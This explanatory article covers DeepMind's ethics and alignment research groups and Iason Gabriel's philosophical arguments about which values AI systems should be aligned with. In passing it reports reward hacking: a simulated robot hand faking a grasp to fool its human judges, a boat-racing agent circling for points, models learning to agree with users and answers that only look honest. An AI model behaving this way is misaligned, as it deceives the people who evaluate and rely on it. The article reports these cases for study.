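# DeepMind's ethics research and the philosophers who entered AI alignment through it

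## What is DeepMind's ethics research, and where does it sit beside technical safety?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) company, in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, into a single unit (Google DeepMind, 2023). Most of the company's researchers build AI systems. Since 2017 a much smaller number have done ethics research, studying what those systems ought to do, whom they may harm and who should decide. Several of these researchers have doctorates in philosophy or the social sciences.

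Much of DeepMind's ethics research concerns value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. This requires a technical method for getting values into a machine, and someone to choose the values. DeepMind's philosophers mostly work on the choice of values, while its technical safety researchers mostly work on the method, looking for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue intended goals and avoid severe harm. Others at DeepMind do sociotechnical research, which studies AI systems together with how they are used and the people and institutions around them. Outsiders tend to call all of this "AI safety", although the people who do it came from different fields and, for some years, disagreed about which dangers deserved attention.

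### How the systems learn

An AI system is software that does a task people ordinarily need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or playing a board game. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go this way, with a win or a loss as its only reward. According to *2017* (2017), DeepMind's review of its year, the program had no human games to copy and developed unconventional strategies over a few days and millions of games against itself.

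It is easy to reward a program for playing Go well because the rules determine who has won, but no rule determines whether a letter of condolence is good. For tasks like the letter, researchers use training from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output people will prefer, and the prediction serves as the reward. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that a simulated robot could learn a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. The same project produced a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human judges as if it were grasping the object.

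A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. Today's chatbots are language models that companies have trained further, in part on feedback from human raters. The raters' judgments, and the instructions the company gives them, help determine how a chatbot answers questions about abortion or chest pain. Reward hacking occurs here too. If raters like agreement, the model learns to agree with people even when they are wrong. A programmer can improve the training method without asking what the raters should reward, and this is roughly where moral and political philosophers can contribute.

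### Two communities around 2017

When DeepMind set up its ethics unit, two groups of researchers were already studying what could go wrong with AI, and they had little to do with each other.

The AI ethics community worked on systems already in use. Its best-known finding came from the journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica, who in 2016 examined a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to score how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had given a higher-risk score to about 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants. The vendor answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims could be true. Computer scientists soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both senses at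 once, so somebody has to decide which sense matters more.

People in this community came from computer science, law, sociology and journalism. They met at workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which grew into a conference in February 2018. Their working assumption was that very capable machines were less of a danger than institutions using mediocre ones on people with little power to object. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* in 2016 that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already deployed.

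The AI safety community worked largely on systems that did not exist yet. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the central worry, that a machine far more capable than people could do irreversible damage, including causing human extinction, if its makers got its objective slightly wrong. In the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei and colleagues turned parts of that worry into problems, such as reward hacking, that engineers could study on existing systems. Safety researchers published preprints, ran workshops at machine-learning conferences and argued at length on web forums such as LessWrong. They assumed that AI would keep getting more capable, perhaps past human level, and that work on controlling it had to start well before then.

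This is a rough division between two loosely defined groups, and some of their problems were similar. A court's risk score that predicts rearrest, when the judge wants to know whether someone will commit a crime, has much the same fault as the robot hand, because the measure is a poor proxy for what was intended. But in 2017 few people published in both areas, and a company that wanted advice on AI's dangers had to decide whom to ask.

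### From Ethics & Society to HEART

DeepMind recruited safety researchers first, and by the end of 2017 it had what its review of the year called an "established technical safety team". An undated page from the company's old website, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, divides that team's work into specification (stating an objective that matches what the designer wants), robustness (keeping the system reliable in unexpected conditions) and assurance (being able to monitor and control the system).

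DeepMind launched its ethics unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, on 3 October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, its co-leads, Legassick and Harding (2017), wrote that it aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. IBTimes UK reported that the company had been preparing the unit for more than 18 months and that the unit's questions included privacy, the economics of automation and "AI morality and values". Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that the unit had eight full-time researchers, six outside fellows and nine partner institutions, and planned to reach 25 full-time employees within a year.

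The University of Manchester's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) lists all six fellows: Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey. DeepMind did not pay them, and they signed no non-disclosure agreements, as Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* reported. Bostrom was the only philosopher among them, and Verity Harding did not come from philosophy either. She had a degree in modern history and had worked on security policy for Google and as a special adviser to Nick Clegg, then Britain's deputy prime minister, according to Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding*. At the start, then, this was a policy and public-engagement unit with a philosopher among its advisers. Early on, DeepMind supported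 public discussions and citizens' juries on AI with the Royal Society and the RSA, a British charity, and gave unrestricted grants to several universities.

In their launch post, Legassick and Harding praised Angwin's study and the work of Crawford and Calo. Yet one of the unit's first fellows was Bostrom, the person most closely associated with the fears that Crawford and Calo considered a distraction. DeepMind was therefore drawing on both communities, at least on paper, but it assigned their subjects to separate bodies. Suleyman told Wired UK, in an interview that Quartz relayed, that an older, secret internal ethics board dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He thought AGI was 10 to 30 years away. The new unit would study algorithmic bias, accountability and autonomous weapons, and publish its findings.

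It is harder to establish what became of the unit. In September 2019, DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) still introduced Harding as the unit's co-lead. Suleyman, who led the company's ethics work according to Sifted, left for a job at Google that December, as DeepMind (2019) announced. The unit probably outlasted his departure. In March 2021, 15 months after he left, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, an American non-profit, welcomed the DeepMind researcher William Isaac to its advisory board, and HRDAG (2021) listed his employer as DeepMind's "Ethics and Society Team". This appears to be the last dated use of the name.

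When the unit launched, Quartz saw no indication that it would examine DeepMind's own work. At some point its role changed, even where its name did not. An undated DeepMind recruitment notice, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, describes the team's whole purpose as working with internal projects. The successful applicant would assess the risks of DeepMind's life-science research and draft guidelines for the scientists doing it.

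DeepMind's ethics teams also appear under other names. A second undated notice, DeepMind's *Ethics Research Scientist*, advertises a post on an "Ethics Research Team" that would publish peer-reviewed work and also support training and internal review. The notice uses the company's old name, which suggests it predates the April 2023 merger. The team outlived the merger, since MINT Research's *Iason Gabriel* lists the political philosopher Iason Gabriel as a member of Google DeepMind's Ethics Research Team. According to Harding's Cambridge biography, she founded a "Policy and Partnerships team", whose purpose it describes in nearly the same words as the 2017 launch. A later biography, Bennett School's *Verity Harding*, describes her as co-founder of the company's policy, ethics and sociotechnical teams.

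Judging from job titles, the unit may have split up instead of closing, with policy and outreach, ethics research, and the review of internal projects becoming three separate functions. An outside directory, Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), lists the unit as defunct but gives no date or cause. Neither DeepMind nor Google appears to have announced or explained an ending.

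Later changes are better documented. In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams from its Google Research division into Google DeepMind, as part of a reorganisation set out in its *Building for our AI future*. By November Google DeepMind was recruiting for the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART), part of a larger "responsibility research" group. Gabriel leads HEART, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's 2026–27 programme, *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*. *William Isaac*, a profile on the site of the AI governance research institute GovAI, still lists Isaac as Google DeepMind's head of ethics research, so HEART did not simply replace all that came before it.

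The two recruitment notices differ in emphasis. For the Ethics Research Team, DeepMind wanted someone to study how AI affects "vulnerable, marginalised or otherwise disadvantaged groups", and listed feminist methodology and participatory methods among the desirable skills, language typical of the AI ethics community of 2017. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment* emphasises anticipating the implications of advanced systems "ahead of time", AI agents and value alignment, in partnership with the safety teams. It still lists experience of diverse communities as an advantage in a candidate. Two advertisements are weak evidence that the research programme changed, but the publications of those years show a similar shift, as DeepMind's ethicists moved from the harms of language models to assistants that plan and act for a user.

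In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported the latest change, a plan to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into the Google division that handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal had reported the plan first. Some of the staff feared for their independence. It is not public whether HEART was among the teams that moved. The Oxford programme lists Gabriel at Google DeepMind for the academic year that has just begun, but its organisers may have written the entry before the move.

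### Three groups that outsiders merge

A DIGITIMES headline called the departing staff an "AI safety team". The label is understandable, since their duties included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Journal. But DeepMind has another team with "safety" in its name, which does different work and is led by different people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists technical safety, ethics and governance as separate teams. The researchers fall into three groups according to the question they work on.

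Gabriel is the central figure among the philosophers who work on alignment. He has a doctorate in political philosophy from Oxford, taught there, and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan. He and his co-authors ask which aims and limits an AI system ought to have, and how to justify them to people with different moral views. His 2020 paper on values and alignment is the usual starting point. Henry Shevlin joined the company in May 2026 with the title "Philosopher", to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. His training differs from Gabriel's; Shevlin (2026) describes himself as a philosopher of cognitive science. Political philosophers and philosophers of mind have rather little reading in common, so "DeepMind's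 philosophers" is a loose grouping.

Sociotechnical researchers start by asking what harm a system does in use, whom it harms, and how to measure that harm. Isaac took his doctorate in political science at Michigan State University and advised human rights statisticians before he joined DeepMind. Laura Weidinger is the first author of the company's best-known taxonomy of the ways language models can cause harm. Kevin McKee came from social psychology and studies both how people and AI cooperate and how fairly AI treats queer people, as he recounts in DeepMind's *Advocating for the LGBTQ+ community in AI research*. These researchers use the methods of the social sciences (interviews, surveys, experiments on users) and also test models. Their work overlaps with that of the philosophers. Gabriel and Weidinger have written several papers together, and an outsider could not sort every author on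 those papers into one group or the other.

The technical group is more clearly defined. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the company's main group for technical work on existential risks from AI. Rohin Shah, who heads the team, has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, and Sebastian Farquhar has one in machine learning from Oxford. Legg, the co-founder, ranks above them. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the mathematical definition of machine intelligence and leads the company's AGI Safety Council. The team is small for a company of Google's size, though larger than any group of philosophers there is likely to be. A 2024 reply in a discussion of *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* put the alignment and frontier safety teams together at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundary,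 after growth of 39 per cent the year before.

Not everyone on this team thinks catastrophe is likely. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, and that the harder problem is getting a company with competing priorities to adopt known safety measures. He and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the team now concentrates more on getting its work into production. So the technical researchers have moved towards present products while the philosophers have moved towards future systems, and the old division by time horizon describes DeepMind less well than it did in 2017. The two groups still differ in training. The HEART notice called for a doctorate in philosophy, social science, computer science or a related field, but on the technical side of AI it called only for "knowledge of the technical AI landscape".

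## What should an AI system be aligned with?

Value alignment needs both a method and a choice of values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls these the technical and normative problems. His paper is mainly about the normative problem of which values or principles, if any, to encode in a system. Other philosophers, such as Dale and Saad in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the subject the same way.

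Gabriel appears to have consulted widely. In his acknowledgements, he thanks technical safety researchers at DeepMind, including Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg, and four of the six fellows of DeepMind Ethics & Society (Bostrom, Coyle, Felten and Manyika).

The difficulty of the normative problem depends on how much we want from an AI system. The minimalist conception, as Gabriel calls it, requires only tying the system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes. The maximalist conception requires the system to follow the correct or best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. Minimalists start from the observation that pushing almost any single measure to its extreme would be bad for people. Gabriel agrees, but thinks we may eventually need more than minimalism, because a system could be safe and reliable and still fall far short of what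 is best. For example, a medical assistant that never hurt a patient but served only the rich would arguably meet the minimalist standard.

Despite the phrase "correct or best", Gabriel denies that somebody must first discover the true moral theory. Even a person who had found it could not expect to persuade everyone else, so Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose principles.

### Can the values wait?

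Gabriel argues against what he calls the simple thesis, the view that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like afterwards. If the thesis were true, engineers could build the machine now and leave the philosophy for later. His argument begins with how the systems learn.

He concentrates on reinforcement learning, which in 2020 he considered a particularly promising route to more advanced AI. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. The value of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …, and the agent looks for the course with the largest sum.

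Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes alone. Act utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, hold that the right act is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Their calculation resembles that of an agent trained to maximize reward, with happiness in place of reward. Gabriel infers that reward-maximizing agents will probably be easier to align with consequentialist theories than with others.

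Other theories fit less well. Some philosophers, called satisficers, think morality requires only that people have enough of certain goods, but an agent that always seeks more has no natural place to stop. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had proposed a partial remedy, an agent that is indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. Rights are harder to fit because they rule out doing certain things to a person even when the total benefit would be larger. Kantian and contractualist theories are harder still, because they require an agent to understand what a reason is and test its reasons before it acts, and in 2020 few artificial agents could do anything like that.

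Rights are difficult to write into a reward. Suppose an assistant loses 100 points for every falsehood it tells a user. It will then tell a falsehood whenever doing so earns it more than 100 points. If the penalty were infinite, the assistant would probably end up silent, because almost any statement has some small chance of being false and the assistant would give up everything else to reduce that chance. A programmer can instead state the limits separately from the reward, a method called constrained optimisation. Gabriel considers this perhaps the most promising approach, but he notes that someone must specify the constraints completely in advance, and that agents tend to respect them only approximately.

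Gabriel concludes cautiously that the methods people use to build AI may influence which values they can put into it, so if we want machines that are compatible with many moral outlooks, engineers will have to design for that deliberately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, went further in its introduction to an interview with him, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), which describes the normative and the technical as "inseparable". Gabriel makes the more defensible claim that they are "not fully independent".

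### Learning values by watching people

Programmers may not need to write down an AI system's values. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers from examples of behaviour what reward people seem to be pursuing. Gabriel considers three ways to teach morality indirectly like this. An agent could imitate a moral expert, or learn from records of very large numbers of people. Programmers could also let many agents interact in a simulated society and keep those that behaved best.

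Each of these approaches still requires someone to make a moral choice. Someone must pick the expert, decide which data to use and whether to leave out the behaviour of sociopaths and fanatics, or define what counts as behaving best in the simulated society. These difficulties reflect the old distinction between facts and values. A complete record of what people do and believe would not establish what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken.

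The Moral Machine experiment asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe the resulting preferences as noisy. Some tendencies were clear, such as saving more lives over fewer, but respondents in poorer countries also tended to give more weight to the lives of people of higher status. A car that learned from those answers would learn that preference too, and anyone who wanted to remove it would need a moral reason from outside the data.

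### Six targets and one request

Researchers say they want AI to follow our instructions, intentions, preferences or values, often as if these were the same thing. Gabriel separates six possible targets and gives reasons for moving from each to the next, mostly for the simple case of one person with one agent.

An invented case shows how they differ. Tom owes £8,000 from gambling. He has £5,000 in savings, including £900 for the rent due on Friday. On Wednesday night he tells an AI assistant with access to his bank account, "Move my savings to my betting account."

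**Instructions.** An assistant that does exactly what Tom says moves all £5,000, and the rent payment fails on Friday. Gabriel objects that this target is too literal. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Writing an instruction that includes everything we care about is very hard, and an agent that optimises an almost correct one can still cause a disaster.

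**Expressed intentions.** Tom meant only the money he could spare, but he forgot about the rent. An assistant that follows his intention moves £4,100 and tells him why it held back the rest. It needs to know a good deal about rent, landlords and what people leave unsaid. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set this target for technical research in 2018. Gabriel thinks it is worth pursuing but sees reasons to go further. Very fast systems will face situations in which no human has had time to form an intention. People's intentions can also be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and an assistant that understands Tom perfectly will still send his money to the bookmaker.

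**Revealed preferences.** What Tom does may be a better guide than what he says. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and an AI system could do the same. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the usual formula in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*: the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the choice's expected utility, or how good its results are for the person on average, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Tom has put money into his betting account on nine of the last ten paydays. The odds that he bets are then nine to one, so the formula gives betting an expected utility about 2.2/β higher than not betting (2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9). An assistant using this estimate would make the transfer, and next payday it might do so before he asks.

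The formula allows for random slips, but Tom's compulsion pushes him the same way every payday, so the assistant counts it as a preference. The assistant also can't tell from the ten paydays alone whether Tom enjoys gambling or hates it and is desperate to win back what he owes. Inferring rewards from behaviour generally has this problem, since many different rewards would explain the same conduct. Behaviour is also a poor guide to rare situations such as emergencies, where getting things right may matter most.

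More fundamentally, Gabriel questions why revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose things that harm them, which he attributes partly to addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And deprived people often come to want less, so a machine that served their preferences would help keep them deprived.

**Informed preferences.** The assistant could instead do what Tom would want if he were rational and knew the facts. Suppose the bookmaker keeps 5 per cent of what customers stake. Tom would lose £205 on average by betting £4,100 once, and more if he bet again with whatever came back. If he wants to get out of debt, an informed Tom would not make the transfer, so the assistant declines it and offers to pay the £4,100 to his lender.

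But perhaps Tom knows the odds and cares more about the excitement than the debt. Then his informed preference is to bet, and the assistant sends the money. Gabriel cites David Hume, who held that a person can be perfectly informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including self-destruction. Other philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, think some ends are themselves irrational. On that view, it would be irrational to spend one's life counting blades of grass. Gabriel finds this idea too disputed to build on, and looks for a target that people disagree about less.

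**Interests.** Gabriel considers what is objectively good for a person a better target for alignment. Accounts of well-being differ, but most include health, security, shelter, education, relationships and autonomy. An assistant that serves Tom's interests refuses the transfer, however much he wants the excitement. Gabriel proposes that AI should be safe and, as a rough limit on its acceptable use, should not act against human interests.

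Autonomy is on the list, though, so the assistant has to weigh Tom's control over his own money against his solvency, and the list includes no method for doing so. If the surest way to protect Tom is to tell him, falsely, that the bank's systems are down, the lie may well be in his interest and may still be wrong. Gabriel's own examples of acts that serve someone's interests but are wrong are theft, which can benefit the thief, and punishing an innocent scapegoat to prevent violence, which can benefit a whole society. Aligning AI with interests also doesn't settle how to trade one person's good against another's, or whether future people and animals count.

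**Values.** Under Gabriel's last target, the agent does what morality requires, as a person or society defines it. He does not think this requires settling whether moral facts exist. In practice a machine can only follow somebody's beliefs about value, and there are good reasons to follow a community's moral beliefs even if no moral facts support them, since shared beliefs help people cooperate. This target is attractive mainly because it can combine the others. A set of principles can leave most decisions to the user and still forbid some actions.

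Whether the assistant transfers Tom's savings now depends on its principles. John Stuart Mill thought that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm someone else. If Tom lives alone, an assistant that follows Mill warns him honestly and makes the transfer. If he has two children to feed from the same account, it may refuse. An assistant whose principles put compassion first might refuse in both cases, though presumably without lying to him.

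So the assistant moves Tom's betting money out of his savings if it follows his instructions, intentions or revealed preferences, and leaves it there if it follows his interests. With informed preferences, the answer depends on what Tom ultimately cares about, and with values, it depends on which principles somebody has chosen. An engineer can at least begin to collect data on instructions, choices and health, but values, the target Gabriel prefers, are the least definite of the six. He more or less admits this when he names the two main difficulties, which are what the principles should be and who has the right to select them.

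### From one user to a society

Tom's case still involves only one user, whereas Gabriel and Ghazavi consider technology's effects on society. They reject the familiar claim that technology is neutral and only its users are good or bad, because a technology changes which outcomes people can reach and which they are likely to choose. Planners in Atlanta routed a motorway, Interstate 20, so that it would serve, in the mayor's words, as "the boundary between the white and Negro communities". The road would keep people apart even if every driver on it were free of prejudice. The argument doesn't depend on the builders' intentions either. Any technology used on a large scale makes some ways of life easier and others harder, so its designers bear some responsibility for the result.

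Gabriel and Ghazavi think AI differs from roads in both degree and kind. It makes little sense to ask whether a car is caring, though one can ask whether its designers cared about pedestrians. An AI system responds to its surroundings in so many ways that one can sensibly ask whether it would act with care across a wide range of situations, including ones its designers never imagined. People can therefore build richer values into an AI system than into a road, but they can also get more of those values wrong.

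Technical discussion of alignment had mostly concerned a single operator. Gabriel and Ghazavi call for social value alignment, in which AI systems embody principles widely endorsed by the people whose lives they affect. They count the racially biased risk scores used in American courts as failures of alignment in this sense. The scores may have served the courts that bought them, but they also affected defendants, whom nobody had consulted. Classifying such cases as alignment failures is useful because it describes central worries of the AI ethics and safety communities in the same terms.

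If ten million people use the same assistant as Tom, its developer's decision about his case becomes a policy on gambling. A rule against transfers to bookmakers would protect Tom, but it would also annoy many people who bet £5 on a Saturday and can afford it. Adding up everybody's preferences would let the larger group win, whatever happened to Tom. Gabriel and Ghazavi want principles that people with different moral views could accept, and they think these should come from open and inclusive discussion.

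### The case for keeping the problems apart

Two years before Gabriel's paper, Paul Christiano argued for treating the technical problem separately. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, and leaves out the problem of working out which thing is right. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific term “intent alignment”.

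Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys you apples because they believe you like apples, when you actually prefer oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned with you. A better-informed assistant would make fewer mistakes without being any more aligned. Christiano draws the line there because he thinks the problems on the other side, which include moral and psychological errors, are much less urgent, and because he expects them to need completely different techniques.

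Another reason to start where he does is that a carefully chosen set of principles is useless if nobody can make a system follow it. An assistant that sincerely tries to help, by contrast, would also try to find out what its user wants, and would ask when the matter was important enough. On this view, philosophers can keep working while engineers prevent the worst outcomes, and may later have capable AI systems to help them.

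Gabriel's objection to the simple thesis mostly does not apply to Christiano's position. Christiano claims that one problem is more urgent than another, which could be true even if the training method favours some moral theories. He does not claim that engineers could load any values they liked into a finished system.

A bigger problem for Christiano is defining what Tom wants. He concedes that the phrase "what H wants", where H is the operator, is "even more problematic" than the word "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. But four of Gabriel's six targets are rival accounts of what Tom wants. The assistant could ask Tom, as Christiano suggests, but he would say yes on Wednesday night and perhaps no on Thursday morning, and somebody would have to decide which answer counts. Christiano's definition also doesn't protect anyone besides the operator, so an assistant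 could be perfectly aligned by that definition while helping a man empty his mother's bank account.

The separation therefore works well as a division of labour, since the people who can stop a robot hand from deceiving its judges aren't necessarily the people to ask about paternalism. But it is a poor reason for a company to put off the moral questions, because as soon as the company releases an assistant that can move money, whatever the assistant does when Tom asks will reflect a moral choice.

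### Do written principles change the argument?

Gabriel wrote before chatbots became common, and his argument that reward-maximising methods favour consequentialism should be reconsidered. Developers have since found ways to train language models on principles written in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle, revises it, and is then trained on the revisions. Developers don't have to turn a principle such as "do not deceive people" into a formula, so they can write one about rights as easily as one about happiness.

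This removes much of the difficulty that Gabriel saw in specifying non-consequentialist values, but it still relies on optimisation. In a second stage of the original method, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its verdicts become the reward for reinforcement learning. The prohibition on deceit is therefore one of many factors that raise or lower a score. The model being trained could also learn to write answers that only look honest to the judging model, as the robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping.

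Christiano raises a different doubt, which is that the objective that shaped a system may not be the system's own motive. Natural selection optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, yet most people do not try to maximise their number of descendants. Similarly, an agent that got its habits by maximising reward might simply keep its promises, without calculation. If so, the resemblance between reinforcement learning and utilitarianism is weaker evidence about the finished system than Gabriel supposed.

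It is also not obvious that very capable systems must be maximisers. The usual argument that they must be is that an agent without a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes could be led through a series of trades that left it worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reply that an agent with gaps in its ranking can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already refused. They also point out that fully consistent maximisation is infeasible to compute for many sets of preferences.

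Zhi-Xuan and colleagues were less hopeful about written principles. Language models at the time had trouble matching human judgment on subtle moral questions, and the researchers doubted that imitation and self-criticism could teach them to reason reliably. The studies behind that doubt date from 2024 and earlier, and developers have replaced the models several times since, so we can infer little from them about current systems. The doubt itself is harder to dismiss, because without an independent standard of good moral reasoning, we can check a machine's conclusions only against our own, which are often wrong.

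On balance, written principles weaken Gabriel's specific claim about consequentialism but not his general one, because the method still affects which values a system learns. Training on written principles probably favours values that someone can put into a sentence and that a judge can check in a single answer. Tact, or loyalty over many years, may be harder to teach this way. Somebody also has to write the principles, so the normative problem largely remains.

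### What is wrong with preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who worked at MIT, Berkeley, University College London and Cambridge, agree with Gabriel that preferences are the wrong target, and they take the criticism further. They describe a "preferentist" approach with four assumptions: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many means satisfying their preferences added together. They think most alignment research relies on at least two of these. They offer their article as a research agenda and deliberately cover many points with brief arguments, so it is best to judge each point separately.

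The most technical of them concerns what a reward can represent. Suppose Tom asked his assistant in January never to let him bet his savings, and it agreed. A reward that depends only on the present situation will be the same for a transfer that breaks this promise as for one that doesn't, unless the description of the situation includes the promise. A machine that assigns each option a single number must also treat any two options as equal or one as better, even when the person choosing does not. Someone who must choose between a democracy where they risk poverty and a comfortable life without political freedom, for example, may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal.

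Preferences that change pose a further difficulty. If Tom's tastes change because he learns something, an assistant can follow what he would want with better information. If they change because a betting company's app has made him an addict, his new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, and the assistant can't tell from the preferences alone which set to serve. Serving the current set may also push Tom further in that direction. An assistant that adds up reward across all of a user's requests has an incentive to steer him towards the requests that are easiest to satisfy.

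Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then argue that current practice is better than the theory used to describe it. When a company asks raters which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, the raters judge by a standard the company has given them, not by what they would like for themselves. So training from human feedback, which researchers commonly describe as alignment with human preferences, in effect aligns a system with norms for a particular job. If that is right, developers have been answering Gabriel's normative question from the start, even if they did not realize it.

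They propose making those norms explicit. They consider Gabriel's target, what the agent morally ought to do, too abstract to put into practice, and suggest aligning each system with the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which is not overconfident about what a person wants and leaves hard choices to them. It puts their deeper values ahead of a passing request, does not manipulate them, and refuses to help them harm others.

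This is easier to apply than "what it morally ought to do", and it suits Tom quite well. A good assistant would hold back the rent money, tell him what the bet would probably cost and remind him of what he asked for in January. If he listens to all of this and repeats the request, what the assistant should do is less clear. It would have to weigh respect for his autonomy, which favours the transfer, against respect for his deeper values.

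The assistant's role may settle the matter, but roles differ. Most people would expect a debt adviser to refuse and a bank clerk to ask Tom whether he was sure, while a bookmaker's assistant would have a commercial reason to do what he asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. For a gambling assistant, that would include Tom, his creditors, his children and the bookmaker.

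## How can values be chosen fairly when people disagree?

Tom, his creditors, his children and the bookmaker probably wouldn't agree on a standard for his assistant. Self-interest explains only part of this. The bookmaker may sincerely believe that adults have a right to lose their own money, and a creditor may sincerely believe that gambling is a sin. Better information about the odds wouldn't settle their disagreement.

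Gabriel thinks free and reasonable people will always disagree about how to live. He takes this idea, called reasonable pluralism, from the American political philosopher John Rawls, author of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A company that built one moral doctrine into a widely used AI system would impose it on everyone who rejected it, and Gabriel thinks this could amount to domination if the system were powerful. He also doubts that anyone has the right doctrine. He writes that each of the main moral theories in Western philosophy either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leaves too much undecided.

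Some philosophers hope that humanity will find the true moral theory after a long period of reflection, perhaps with help from AI. Gabriel is agnostic about that. Other philosophers suggest that a person who is unsure which theory is true should give each one a probability and weigh her options accordingly. This may help her decide, but she would still have to justify her probabilities to people who chose different ones.

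Gabriel wants fair principles that would cover only AI, so people could endorse them while keeping their own religions and philosophies. He calls the problem "political not metaphysical", adapting a phrase from Rawls.

This starting point depends on moral choices made before any procedure begins. Gabriel assumes that people are free and equal, and the word "reasonable" excludes some of them. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) count a moral disagreement as reasonable only if the opposing worldviews are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as freedom of thought and tolerance. Someone who wants to silence heretics therefore has no say in the rules. Most people who read political philosophy will accept that exclusion.

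### Principles people already share

One procedure is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different moral reasons. Gabriel begins by looking within single societies. Americans who criticised parole algorithms as biased were judging the software by ideas of fairness that their justice system was already supposed to follow. Engineers could try to build such ideas in from the start.

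But a society's shared principles may be oppressive, and governing a territory doesn't entitle anyone to use AI there however they like. Decent groups with different moral common sense have also fought each other throughout history, so giving each society an AI that shares its morality could reproduce those conflicts. And AI may be hard to divide along borders, as the internet was.

Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is human rights. Someone who thinks life is sacred can accept a right not to be tortured, and so can someone who sees rights as a contract between citizen and state or as a proven way of reducing misery. Philosophers have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

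The main weakness of this procedure is that the principles with the most support give the least guidance. Negative rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, are popular but rule out only certain actions. An assistant could respect all of them and still not know what to do about Tom's savings. Positive rights to food, shelter and health care would give designers more guidance but have much less support worldwide. It is also unclear what human rights require of a machine, since they mainly concern how states treat individuals.

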